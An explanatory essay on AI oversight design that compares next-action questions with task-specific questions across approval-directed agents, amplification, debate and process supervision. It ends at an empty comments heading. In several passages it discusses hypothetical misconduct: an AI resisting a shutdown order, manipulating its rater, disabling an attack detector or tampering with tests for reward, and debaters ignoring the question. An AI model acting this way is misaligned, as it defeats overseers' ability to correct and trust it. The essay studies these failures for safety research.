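# Generic Next-Action Questions and Task-Specific Questions in AI Oversight

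## The two questions and how they differ

An AI agent is a language model set up to act as well as to answer. A person gives it a goal, which it breaks into parts. It then uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, looks at the results, revises its plan and continues until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition that people check on the agent much less often than it acts. Overseeing an agent means judging its work, either to train it or to catch its mistakes. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or both.

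AI oversight can be designed around two kinds of question. One design repeats the *next-action question* at every step: "Given the goal and what has happened so far, what should be done next?" The term also covers the form a judge can use in hindsight, "Was this a good next action?" The other design uses *task-specific questions*, each of which states one concrete task or claim, such as "Which line causes this failure?"

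Either kind of question can be the root of an oversight scheme, the top question from which any smaller ones follow. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones and combining their answers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, illustrates it with the multiplication 351 × 5019 and workers who have fifteen minutes each. A worker can pass 300 × 5019 to one colleague and 51 × 5019 to another, then add 1,505,700 and 255,969 to get 1,761,669. The review also describes something close to a next-action root, for systems that deal with a changing world. After every answer, the designers create a new top-level task of the same form, attach all the observations so far and run the whole computation again. The two approaches differ in their root question, and specific questions can still come up lower down in a scheme with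 a next-action root.

In the LessWrong post *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, Donovan was trying to understand meta-execution, a scheme in which many copies of an AI jointly work out a decision. Donovan's best guess at a simpler version was to start with the specific question one wants answered instead of the generic "what should the agent do next".

### One repair under both questions

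For example, a small program that adds up invoices might fail its test. The test uses prices of 20, 30 and 50, which should total 100, but the program returns 50 because a loop on line 4 stops one item early.

Under the next-action question, the agent's input is the goal ("make the test pass") plus the history, which is empty at the start. Its output is one action, in this case running the test. A scaffold, the program around the language model, carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The agent then gets the same question with the longer history and chooses to open the invoice file. In later rounds it edits line 4, runs the test again and stops when the test passes. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes real repair agents of this design, in which the model itself chooses among tools for searching the code, applying or undoing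 an edit, generating a patch and running tests.

Under task-specific questions, the overseer decides the order in advance. The first question is which line causes the failure, and the answer is line 4. The second is what change repairs it, and the answer is to let the loop run to the last item. The third is whether the change breaks anything else. Suppose it does, because another part of the program passes in price lists that end with a subtotal and gave correct results only because the loop skipped the last entry. The program's other tests expose the problem. Under the next-action question, finding it depends on the agent choosing to run those tests before it stops.

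The next-action question can also be the more useful one. If the test is wrong and the program was right to return 50, an agent asked "which line causes this failure?" will search correct code for a bug. The next-action question lets the agent answer that someone should correct the test.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system close to the fixed-question version. It prompts a model to name suspicious files, then the relevant classes and functions within them, then the exact places to edit. It then prompts for several candidate patches and for tests meant to reproduce the reported error. The system runs these tests and the project's existing ones, and uses the results to rank the patches. The model never chooses what happens next. Agents that do choose can take 30 or 40 turns or more on one problem, which Xia and colleagues say makes it very hard to find the turn where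 things went wrong.

*A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) classifies 66 program repair systems, partly by whether the designer chooses the next repair step (procedural systems) or the model does (agentic systems). This distinction is fairly easy to apply, since two people coding the systems independently agreed on the type of control in 64 of the 66 cases. Who controls the sequence is related to how the question is worded, but a designer's fixed workflow could still contain a stage at which the model gets a next-action question. Repair systems also differ in whether their builders specially trained the model and in what evidence they give it, which the survey records as separate dimensions. A comparison of two finished systems therefore involves several differences at once.

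The comparison has no standard name. Donovan's post uses "indirection" for the extra layer that the generic question adds, while repair researchers use the terms "procedural" and "agentic". *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper on supervising how a model reasons, lists the "designer" of the steps as one of several dimensions, separate from the content of the steps and the person who supervises. The evidence is scattered across proposals for amplification (letting an overseer delegate sub-questions to copies of the AI in training) and debate (two AIs arguing for rival answers before a judge), training experiments, software engineering, and studies of people at work. Few of these sources vary the question while holding everything else constant.

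### Wording, amount of work and addressee

A designer can choose separately how to word the question, how much work a judge assesses at once, and whether to put the question to the agent or to its judge. Writers on oversight often conflate these choices.

Machine learning has long distinguished two kinds of supervision by how much work each judgment covers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) defines outcome supervision as feedback on only the final result, and process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step. For the invoice program, outcome supervision gives a single verdict on the finished repair, while process supervision also gives verdicts on the search, the edit and the test run. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual training methods still rely largely on models that judge only final answers.

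*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally defines a continuous range between the two. Let *H* be the horizon, the number of steps a task takes. In *k*-step supervision, the learner receives a right-or-wrong label at steps *k*, 2*k*, 3*k* and so on. With *k* = 1, nearly every step has a label, which is close to full process supervision. Once *k* reaches *H*, no step has a label and only the outcome remains. The learner always sees the full trajectory of observations and actions, and only the number of labels varies.

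These definitions do not specify how the question is worded, so process supervision is not the same as asking the next-action question. Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of written solutions to mathematics problems. One solution moves from 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14. The question "Is this line of algebra correct?" is about a single step, but it is task-specific, and its answer does not depend on whether expanding the bracket was a wise next step.

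However, the labelling instructions covered more than correctness. A step was labelled "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and "positive" only if it also made progress towards the solution. That second requirement brings in part of the generic next-action question. In an early phase of the project, labellers let solutions continue from neutral steps when there were no positive ones. These solutions often got stuck in an endless run of reasonable remarks that made almost no progress, so the sequence failed the generic question even though every step could pass the specific one.

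Other projects word the question differently. *AutoPRM* (2024), which also used reasoning problems, had annotators find the first step with a significant error, including any step that makes the right answer unreachable unless it is revised. *AutoPRM* then counts every step before that one as correct and every later one as incorrect, so one specific question about a whole solution yields a label for each step. *ToolComp* (2025), which deals with models that use tools, applies a next-action question to process supervision by having annotators judge whether each step was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer".

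The wording changes because an agent's actions, unlike steps in a proof, have no clear-cut correctness, as Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM*. A wrong click on a website does little harm if the agent can press the back button. Going to a login page takes the agent away from the page where it wants to comment, but it cannot comment without logging in. Xi and colleagues therefore train their model to score each action by the estimated chance that the whole task will succeed, using two quantities. "Promise" is that chance after the action, written *Q*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in situation *s*. "Progress" is the change from the chance before the action, *V*(*s*), and is written *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). If the invoice agent has an even chance of success before it opens the right file and a 70 per cent chance afterwards, the action's promise is 0.7 and its progress is 0.2.

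"What should be done next?" can be put to an agent, which answers with an action, or in its backward-looking form to a judge, which answers with a grade. The agent and the judge need not use the same kind of question. An agent can choose its actions by asking what should be done next while its judge asks only whether the tests pass. A judge can also grade each of the agent's moves even when a designer fixed their order.

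It also matters whether the model can act on its answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's reply to a described situation is weak evidence about an agent built on the same model. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few sentences and often lists a few options. Inside a scaffold, the model has to infer those facts from emails, chat messages and files, most of them irrelevant, and its output becomes a real command. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. Still, the same question can test something different when the surrounding material changes, which is a problem for any experiment that gives a model written scenarios and asks it for the next action.

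### What the comparison turns on

An overseer choosing between the two starting points has to weigh generalization, distribution shift, how easily someone can check a single step, and how much human attention each one requires.

Generalization is the degree to which training on some tasks carries over to others. The next-action question is attractive because every task gives practice at the same exercise, so repairing a program and booking a flight could build one skill. Training on task-specific questions covers only the questions that designers thought to include. Using the same wording for every task does not guarantee that training will carry over, though. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), a paper on scoring agents' individual steps, reports that scoring models built for one domain often fail on other tasks or in other environments.

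Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use. Syed and colleagues consider it especially hard for agents, whose own actions change their surroundings. Tool interfaces change, stored knowledge goes out of date, and inputs grow longer than any the model saw in training. With the next-action question, all these changes reach the model through the history, which by the thirty-fifth turn of a bad repair also contains the agent's earlier mistakes. A task-specific question can come with a shorter and cleaner input, but it rests on an assumption, such as that some line is at fault, that may be false in a new situation.

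A step is checkable if a person or a program can tell whether it is right without waiting for the rest of the job. Existing tests can partly answer "Does the change break anything else?", but there is no comparable check for "Was opening this file a good next action?" One substitute is to restart the agent many times from that step and count how often it succeeds, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* notes that this is impossible when actions are irreversible, such as sending an email. Being able to read a step doesn't make it checkable either. In the setting of *The Critical Horizon*, every step is visible but none has been judged right or wrong, and judging one may take an expert or a formal proof. Syed and colleagues find the evidence for step-by-step supervision strongest where steps have self-contained answers, as in mathematics, and think it too early to rank oversight methods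 for agents in real use.

Human attention is the overseer's scarcest resource. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of action grow longer. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the way developers now build and deploy agents harms people's ability to oversee them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers already spread oversight across several stages, by giving instructions beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result, so approving actions one at a time is only a small part of what oversight can involve.

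The number of questions is a poor measure of the effort they require from an overseer. Approving forty single actions may take less effort than properly answering "does this patch break anything else?" once, if the patch touches a dozen files. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes them and how heavy their mental load is. Timing also matters, because if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the overseer has received "notification rather than control", however good the question was.

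## Proposals that ask about each next action

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, made much of the conceptual case for building oversight on the next-action question in essays he wrote in the 2010s. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he imagines a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating *r*(*a*) that Hugh would give each available action *a* if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)].

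Christiano also suggests wording the question as "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action *a*?" For each possible action, a program would estimate how Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It would then take the action with the highest estimate. This is the judge's form of the next-action question, asked before the action instead of after it.

### Approval instead of a goal

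A goal-directed agent chooses the action it expects to lead to the best outcome by some fixed measure, whatever anyone thinks of the action. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest after long thought, which may be a worse move if Hugh is the weaker player. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both.

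He thinks the arrangement can still be worthwhile. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents, and Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if Hugh had far more time, better computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. A program that makes billions of such choices, each backed by the equivalent of long human thought, could play much better than Hugh.

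Judging actions also requires less knowledge than judging outcomes. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano points out that someone who scores whole futures may have to evaluate billions of years of history in worlds that nobody today would understand. Someone who scores an action needs to know only what the AI knows. If an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence, not which box actually does.

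Christiano expects mistakes in this design to be fairly mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work, which Hugh can notice and correct. By contrast, an agent with a wrongly specified goal may work against its users and has a reason to hide the problem.

A generic question needs a carefully designed rating scale as well as a careful judge, because careless ratings can still be dangerous. Christiano gives the example of a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh either rate the decision on what Arthur knew at the time or make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. If a needless wait earned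 0.995 and a collapse still earned 0, waiting would have a slightly higher expected rating than crossing.

### Why most of the ratings are hypothetical

An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to influence the person who gives them. Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward it will receive over time. If Hugh enters the rewards, AIXI gains by controlling what he enters. Arthur may also learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh eventually enters, but he chooses each action by the predicted rating of that action alone. If Arthur could talk Hugh into rating everything highly next week, those later ratings would not count towards today's choice, and Hugh would presumably rate the plan itself low if he considered it today.

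Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs feedback, with, say, a 0.001 per cent chance of heads. Whatever the result, the system predicts what a person would say if consulted after heads, and acts on that prediction. It consults the person only when the coin comes up heads. At this rate, an agent that takes 40 steps per job would consult someone about once in 2,500 jobs. The person can spend hours on the answer, because it may arrive long after the action. These rare consultations keep the person in practice and supply training data.

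This weakens the motive to influence the rater but does not remove it. Christiano notes in the same essay that a flexible system that wanted to cut the person out would still have many opportunities. *Abstract approval-direction* adds that the motive remains whenever a real person looks at a proposed action. An action selected for its high rating might distort a person's judgment just by being viewed, and some safety researchers consider that a fatal flaw. If Hugh enters ratings after Arthur acts, the ratings can also depend on what Arthur has already done, and Christiano would not use that version where the stakes are high.

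Christiano is also unsure whether an intelligent agent of this type can work without internal goals. Arthur might run a calculation because it helps to predict Hugh's ratings, which is already small-scale goal-directed behaviour. He suggests applying the same question again, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This cannot be done for every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers in memory.

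### Amplification and HCH

Hugh's hours of thought and staff of assistants have to come from somewhere if they are to produce training data. Amplification is Christiano's proposal for supplying them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human expert *H* who trains an agent *X* with the help of several copies of *X*. Four processes run in parallel:

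1. The expert takes a question *Q*, writes a subquestion and gets an answer from *X*. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert answers *Q*.
2. A second model, *H′*, learns to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers.
3. *H′* takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with help from *X*.
4. *X* learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

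At first *X* answers at random. The expert can still answer some simple questions alone, and *X* learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use *X*'s answers to handle slightly harder questions, which *X* learns in turn. If all goes well, the expert and the copies of *X* together remain slightly more capable than *X* alone. Questions are split into subquestions only during training, and the finished model may solve the problem by a different method. The subquestions therefore don't give an overseer a record of how the finished model reached an answer.

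Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. In one task, a table sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after *k* moves. The program splits a question about 2*k* moves into one about the first *k* and one about the next *k*. *X* learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The program had to handle only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that people can split up real-world problems.

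HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized limit of the process. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. If Hugh is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that it follows from three smaller results and ask the machine to prove each one. A copy of Hugh receives the first and splits it again. Eventually some copies get questions they can answer alone, and they pass their answers back up. This ends only if the questions get smaller, because a question that every copy passes on unchanged never gets answered.

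Nobody can run an unlimited tree of people, but HCH gives a definite meaning to the rating that Hugh would give "if he considered it at length". It also sets a bound on what amplification can achieve. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, asks whether a group could solve a textbook mathematics problem if no member understood the subject and each had only fifteen minutes with the book. If not, amplification with such overseers could not train an AI to solve it either.

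### One universal question or many tasks

The first design decision Christiano and colleagues list is which tasks to train *X* on. They say the set must be broad enough for *X* to be a useful assistant, and choose question-answering. The training questions have to cover the questions people care about and every subquestion the expert might ask. The designer is responsible for that coverage, and the mix of questions also determines how the model divides its limited capacity.

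The main example compares two designs for a public transport system. The expert might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others about construction and maintenance, and then to a search for comparable projects. Finally, someone has to weigh the answers, which involves value judgments about which risks are acceptable and how to balance costs now against costs later.

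A next-action root question might be "How good would it be to approve the first design today?" A proper answer needs nearly all the same information about costs and passengers, and it also considers options that the comparison leaves out, such as commissioning another survey first. But a model trained only on the next-action question would have no practice at estimating maintenance costs when the expert asked it to, so it would still need training on specific questions.

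A universal question stays the same while its inputs vary. An overseer can ask "How good is action *a* in situation *s*?" about any situation, and Christiano counts this as an advantage. When something unforeseen happens, the agent should do whatever its overseer would most approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance how it should act in that case.

That describes what the agent should do. Whether a trained model predicts approval correctly in an unfamiliar situation is a separate matter. A comment under Saunders's post divides alignment into defining good behaviour in a form that a model could learn and getting a model to learn it reliably. The universal question is a proposal for defining good behaviour. The commenter was optimistic about amplification as progress on that problem, but found reliable learning "super-worrying" for probably every machine-learning approach.

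Christiano concedes that there are far more records of what leads to what than of what a user approves of, but he thinks approval may be easier to teach for small, recurring choices. For example, he had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure. Which method to use is a next-action question within one narrow task, where the range of situations is small enough to sample.

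### Debate, one action at a time

Debate is another way to strengthen the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving two agents the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers may be identical. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

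Their example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which puts Bob ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii instead of answering Bob's case for Bali, she should lose, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge therefore follows a single line of argument instead of reading a full list of each destination's merits.

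This kind of narrowing can turn a huge question into one that is easy to check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half again, and Bob picks again. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that perfect debaters, with a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation, can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. A judge who checks one agent's answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, the class whose answers have a short proof. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy for what human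 judges might achieve.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, had to answer a task-specific question with a known answer, namely which digit the image showed. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time.

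Irving and colleagues say the scheme needs "one debate per action" for an AI that acts, such as one operating a robot, because each action can be worked out only after the previous one has happened. Each debate is an independent game, although the agents may use what they learned in earlier ones. They did not test this extension. A forty-turn software repair would require forty debates in training, so a model that predicts the human judge's verdict would probably have to decide most of them.

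The debate may also end without a fact the judge can check. The vacation debate ends with the question of how long a passport takes, but a debate about whether a repair agent should open the invoice file next ends with a forecast of how the rest of the repair will go. Irving and colleagues warn that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin is never revealed, and the judge often can't see how a job will turn out either.

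Their example of the board game Go is an exception. A novice cannot judge a champion's answer to the next-action question "What is the best move?", but two strong players can play out the rest of the game, and the novice can then count the score. A next action is easier to judge when the debaters can play out its consequences, as they could with a test copy of the invoice program. An agent sending real emails has no such copy, though a wrong verdict does less damage where no single action can do much harm.

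### An unsafe way to split the question

A next-action question can be safe as a root question but become unsafe when someone divides it into subquestions. Saunders splits the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" He judges this split incorrigible, although both subquestions look harmless. A corrigible system is honest with the people it works for, follows their instructions and helps them notice and correct mistakes.

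Splitting the question this way recreates the goal-directed agent that approval was supposed to replace. Only the first subquestion is about the user. Whoever answers the second receives a description of the user's values and looks for the action that scores highest against it. That description will be approximate, and a thorough search may find actions that score well only because of errors in the description.

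*Abstract approval-direction* illustrates the difference with an example in which a user has firmly told an AI to turn itself off, but the AI believes it could do more good by staying on. If the AI is asked which action is best by the user's values, it may conclude that it should keep running. If it is asked how the user would rate staying on after a clear order to stop, it would normally predict a low rating and shut down.

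Christiano warns in *Universality and Security Amplification* that this split could accidentally produce incorrigible behaviour. To avoid this, the person doing the splitting needs good sense and must also know which kinds of optimization cause the problem, which Christiano considered an open theoretical question. A safer split might ask whether the user has already given an instruction that applies, or whether the user would object to the action. But nobody can certify such a list of questions without a more precise definition of corrigibility than the existing one, which Saunders calls imprecise.

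Task-specific subquestions can lose their purpose in the same way. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents work to increase YouTube's revenue. Some propose increasing views as a subgoal. Others pursue that subgoal without knowing what it is for, and succeed by counting every view three times.

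### How much the overseer may read

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in discussions of amplification. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each input, reads as much of it as possible and accepts any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit also applies to the answers to its subquestions. It can pass longer material to other copies without reading it.

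The reason for the limit is security. Christiano uses the word "attack" for any input that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Ten copies of one person would all fall for the same argument, and a corrupted copy could pass it on. If the set of possible inputs is small, designers can search it for attacks beforehand. Saunders reports that Christiano considers a set of 10⁸ inputs probably safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, and translates the sizes into familiar terms:

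| Type of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Christiano's figures in *Universality and Security Amplification* are educated guesses. He reasoned that a person who writes a test query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He expected people looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A test equivalent to 100 million random queries therefore seemed feasible to him, and he would have been surprised if it found an attack on a careful overseer. He did not know how many random queries, between 10⁸ and 10³⁰, it would take for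 attacks to begin to appear.

These limits severely constrain the next-action question, because the history of a long software repair does not fit into 38 words. A low-bandwidth scheme can keep it as the root question, but no single overseer can read the history and answer it, so many overseers have to answer tiny, specific questions about fragments. A high-bandwidth overseer can read the history, including any hostile text the agent picked up from a web page.

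Christiano also works out when a subquery is simpler than its parent, the query it came from. He measures the complexity of a query *Q* as −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the chance of getting *Q* when he picks a query at random. Half the time, he picks by choosing another query and taking one of its *N* subqueries. A subquery that many different queries could produce is therefore more probable, and so simpler, than any one of them. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If *N* is 16, a subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent to be simpler. This requirement is in tension with the lesson of the unsafe split, because the information left out may include information about the user.

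Small inputs also limit what the system can do. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it badly, and after enough rounds of splitting, the system may be unable to use any French and only able to recommend a dictionary. Saunders adds that if the set of inputs is finite, designers could in principle write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the person with the list. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a list could do a job has the same reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. High-bandwidth oversight keeps more human common sense and could start with existing methods, but one corrupted copy could compromise the rest. Saunders therefore warns against finding the scheme plausible because of the high-bandwidth version and then becoming more confident because Christiano is, since his confidence applies mostly to the low-bandwidth version.

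### When the overseer cannot see why an action is good

The main objection to approval-based oversight is that overseers reward only actions whose value they can recognise. If an action is good for reasons that Hugh cannot work out, he gives it a low rating, and Arthur never takes it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up "some large space of possible things your AI could do".

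Christiano grants the objection in his reply but argues that the obvious remedy, rewarding actions by their results, is dangerous. If the owner of a computer network rewards an AI whenever no attack seems to have occurred, the AI may find that disabling the attack detector earns as much reward as stopping the attackers. The overseer has to choose between an agent that fails to use much of what it knows and one that has a reason to mislead the overseer. MONA, a later training method based on approval of each action, gives up some ability.

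Amplification avoids this choice only if the overseer knows everything the agent knows about the action. Arbital's *Informed oversight* treats this requirement as a serious obstacle even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose an overseer *B* gives the agent a reward *B*(*y*) for an action *y* whose real value is *U*(*y*). The reward has the intended effect if *B*(*y*) estimates *U*(*y*) at least as well as the agent could. Being smarter does not guarantee this, because the agent may have learned a regularity from its training data that the overseer would miss in the same data.

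*Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains how amplification is supposed to close the gap. Each new agent is stronger than the last but much weaker than the amplified team that oversees it, and it must explain its actions in as much detail as the team demands. The team audits a random selection of actions very thoroughly and harshly punishes any sign of subversion. But nothing guarantees that the explanations match the agent's actual reasoning, and the FAQ calls producing comprehensible explanations a major open problem.

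An overseer can answer some task-specific questions, such as "Do the tests pass?", without foresight. But an agent rewarded for passing tests might tamper with them, so the overseer should also ask whether the edit changed any test. A program can answer both questions. Nobody can run such tests on the accelerator until it is built.

### Approval without amplification

Christiano's answers rely heavily on amplification, but Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks the case for approval might survive without it, as he explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the repeated cycle of strengthening an overseer and training a new agent from it. Byrnes has never believed that this cycle would produce very powerful AI, but he wants to keep the idea of an agent that does only what its supervisors would want.

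Byrnes starts from Abram Demski's 2018 discussion of wireheading, which means getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces it. An agent might rewrite its own scoring function. The remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by its current function, which gives a low score to a plan to rewrite that function. An agent scored by a person might manipulate the person instead. Approval-direction is the corresponding remedy, because the person, as they are now, would reject a plan to brainwash them.

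In practice, no person could inspect the plans, because a useful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations and its plans would be in terms that people cannot read. A learned imitation of the supervisor would have to do the rating, and it might rate plans differently from the real supervisor. It would also be limited to the supervisor's knowledge, so it could not judge a nanotechnology proposal that the supervisor did not understand. Byrnes acknowledges both problems but rejects amplification as the solution.

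The post adds a comparison with human pride. In its example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval later by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the plan now, finds the plan appalling and drops it. Byrnes attributes this to a proposed component of the brain's reward system called "Approval Reward", and concludes that present approval can guide a generally intelligent mind. He concedes that people sometimes carry out such plans anyway and that he has no plan for building an AI this way.

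In the comments, Byrnes adds that the admired figure could be Jesus or a cartoon character. Neither could assess string theory, yet a physicist might behave differently because of what that figure would think. The example suggests that a general standard such as honesty can carry over to fields where the overseer has no expertise, though someone still has to ask specific questions to find out whether the physics is right. A commenter objects that imagined approval has no feedback to correct it if it drifts from what is good.

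## Arguments that a specific question does not bind the answer

Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that a specific question, such as a request for the sum of two numbers, no longer limits what counts as an answer when a person judges the answers and the AI is capable enough. His main example is debate, but he thinks any system that relies on human approval has the same problem. People approve of an AI that solves the task they set, but they also approve of many other things it could do instead.

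### Why a judge might reward a different answer

Collman assumes a consequentialist judge, meaning one who picks whichever option they expect to have the best results. He calls his case the question-ignoring argument:

1. Whatever question the debaters receive, the judge is implicitly answering another one: "Which decision would be best for the world according to my values?"
2. Once enough is at stake, the judge acts on that implicit question and disregards the instruction to pick the best answer.
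3. With the best possible debaters, a great deal is always at stake, because they could provide extremely valuable information at any time.
4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question that someone happened to ask.
5. The judge has already read the information by the time of the verdict. A debater will therefore argue that rewarding it trains the system to provide more of the same.

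Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that the world would be better off if his answer won. The judge has instructions to choose the response that best answers the question, but Collman expects the judge to choose Bob's anyway.

Bob could also say "4" and then add his plan. But if answers have a maximum length, the arithmetic takes up space he could use for something more valuable. In effect, the debaters are competing to find the text of that length whose selection would do the most good, and that text is usually the same whatever the question.

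Under these premises, a task-specific root question becomes a next-action question, because the judge is deciding what to do next and the options are to reward one text or the other. An overseer who starts with "What should be done next?" has already allowed for Bob's answer, so the argument mainly removes an apparent advantage of specific questions.

Bob's plan is easier to carry out under the original instructions from Irving and colleagues. They ask for information that is "useful" as well as true, so the plan could win without the judge breaking any rule. Stricter wording helps only if people follow it. In the forum discussion *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), abramdemski says that any judging rule must be one that a person would plausibly follow, both early in training, when the debaters are poor, and late, when they are very good.

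*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, lists what developers would have to show before relying on debate. The list includes a related assumption, that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Collman thinks this could fail even if the judge comes to believe only true statements, because a judge can know which answer is correct and still decide that the other should win.

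He is more than 99 per cent confident that this is an issue for perfect debaters with consequentialist human judges. He is less sure about real systems, and gives a 70 per cent chance that the problem is too serious to ignore and has no trivial fix that he has missed. He expects the problem to appear soon after a system becomes better than its users at knowing which question they should ask next, when the information it could offer becomes valuable enough to outweigh whatever harm the judge sees in breaking the rules.

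### What this would do to training

Collman expects debaters to drift gradually away from the question. They might begin by clarifying it, then adjust or generalise it, then add unrelated information, and finally ignore it. He would consider a system that always gave people the most useful information in the world a good problem to have, but he worries about the training before that point.

Designers normally steer a system by asking it different questions. If "What is 2 + 2?" and "Which line causes this failure?" both produce Bob's plan, the two questions supply the same training example. To get a different example, someone would have to change the world enough to make other information more valuable than the plan. Publishing the plan is one such change, so Bob would not keep repeating it unless it called for something people still hadn't done.

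Choosing questions carefully would also give less protection if debaters could talk about anything. Designers might know of a narrow set of questions on which honest answers reliably win, or on which a wrong answer does little harm, but a debater could instead look for the subject on which the judge is easiest to fool. Collman suspects that most judges would lean towards a radical plan to save the world over a reminder to follow the rules.

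The same incentive applies at every step of a debate. After making one valuable claim, a debater can either justify it further or make another. Collman expects transcripts full of important claims with only as much support as they need. That could be fine for ideas that people can test easily and safely, but perhaps neither debater has a reason to check whether a test is as safe as it looks.

In the comments, he stresses most that this makes misalignment harder to detect. If an AI ignores a question today, its overseers can take that as a sign that something is wrong. They can't if a well-behaved AI would sometimes do the same.

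### Replies from the comments

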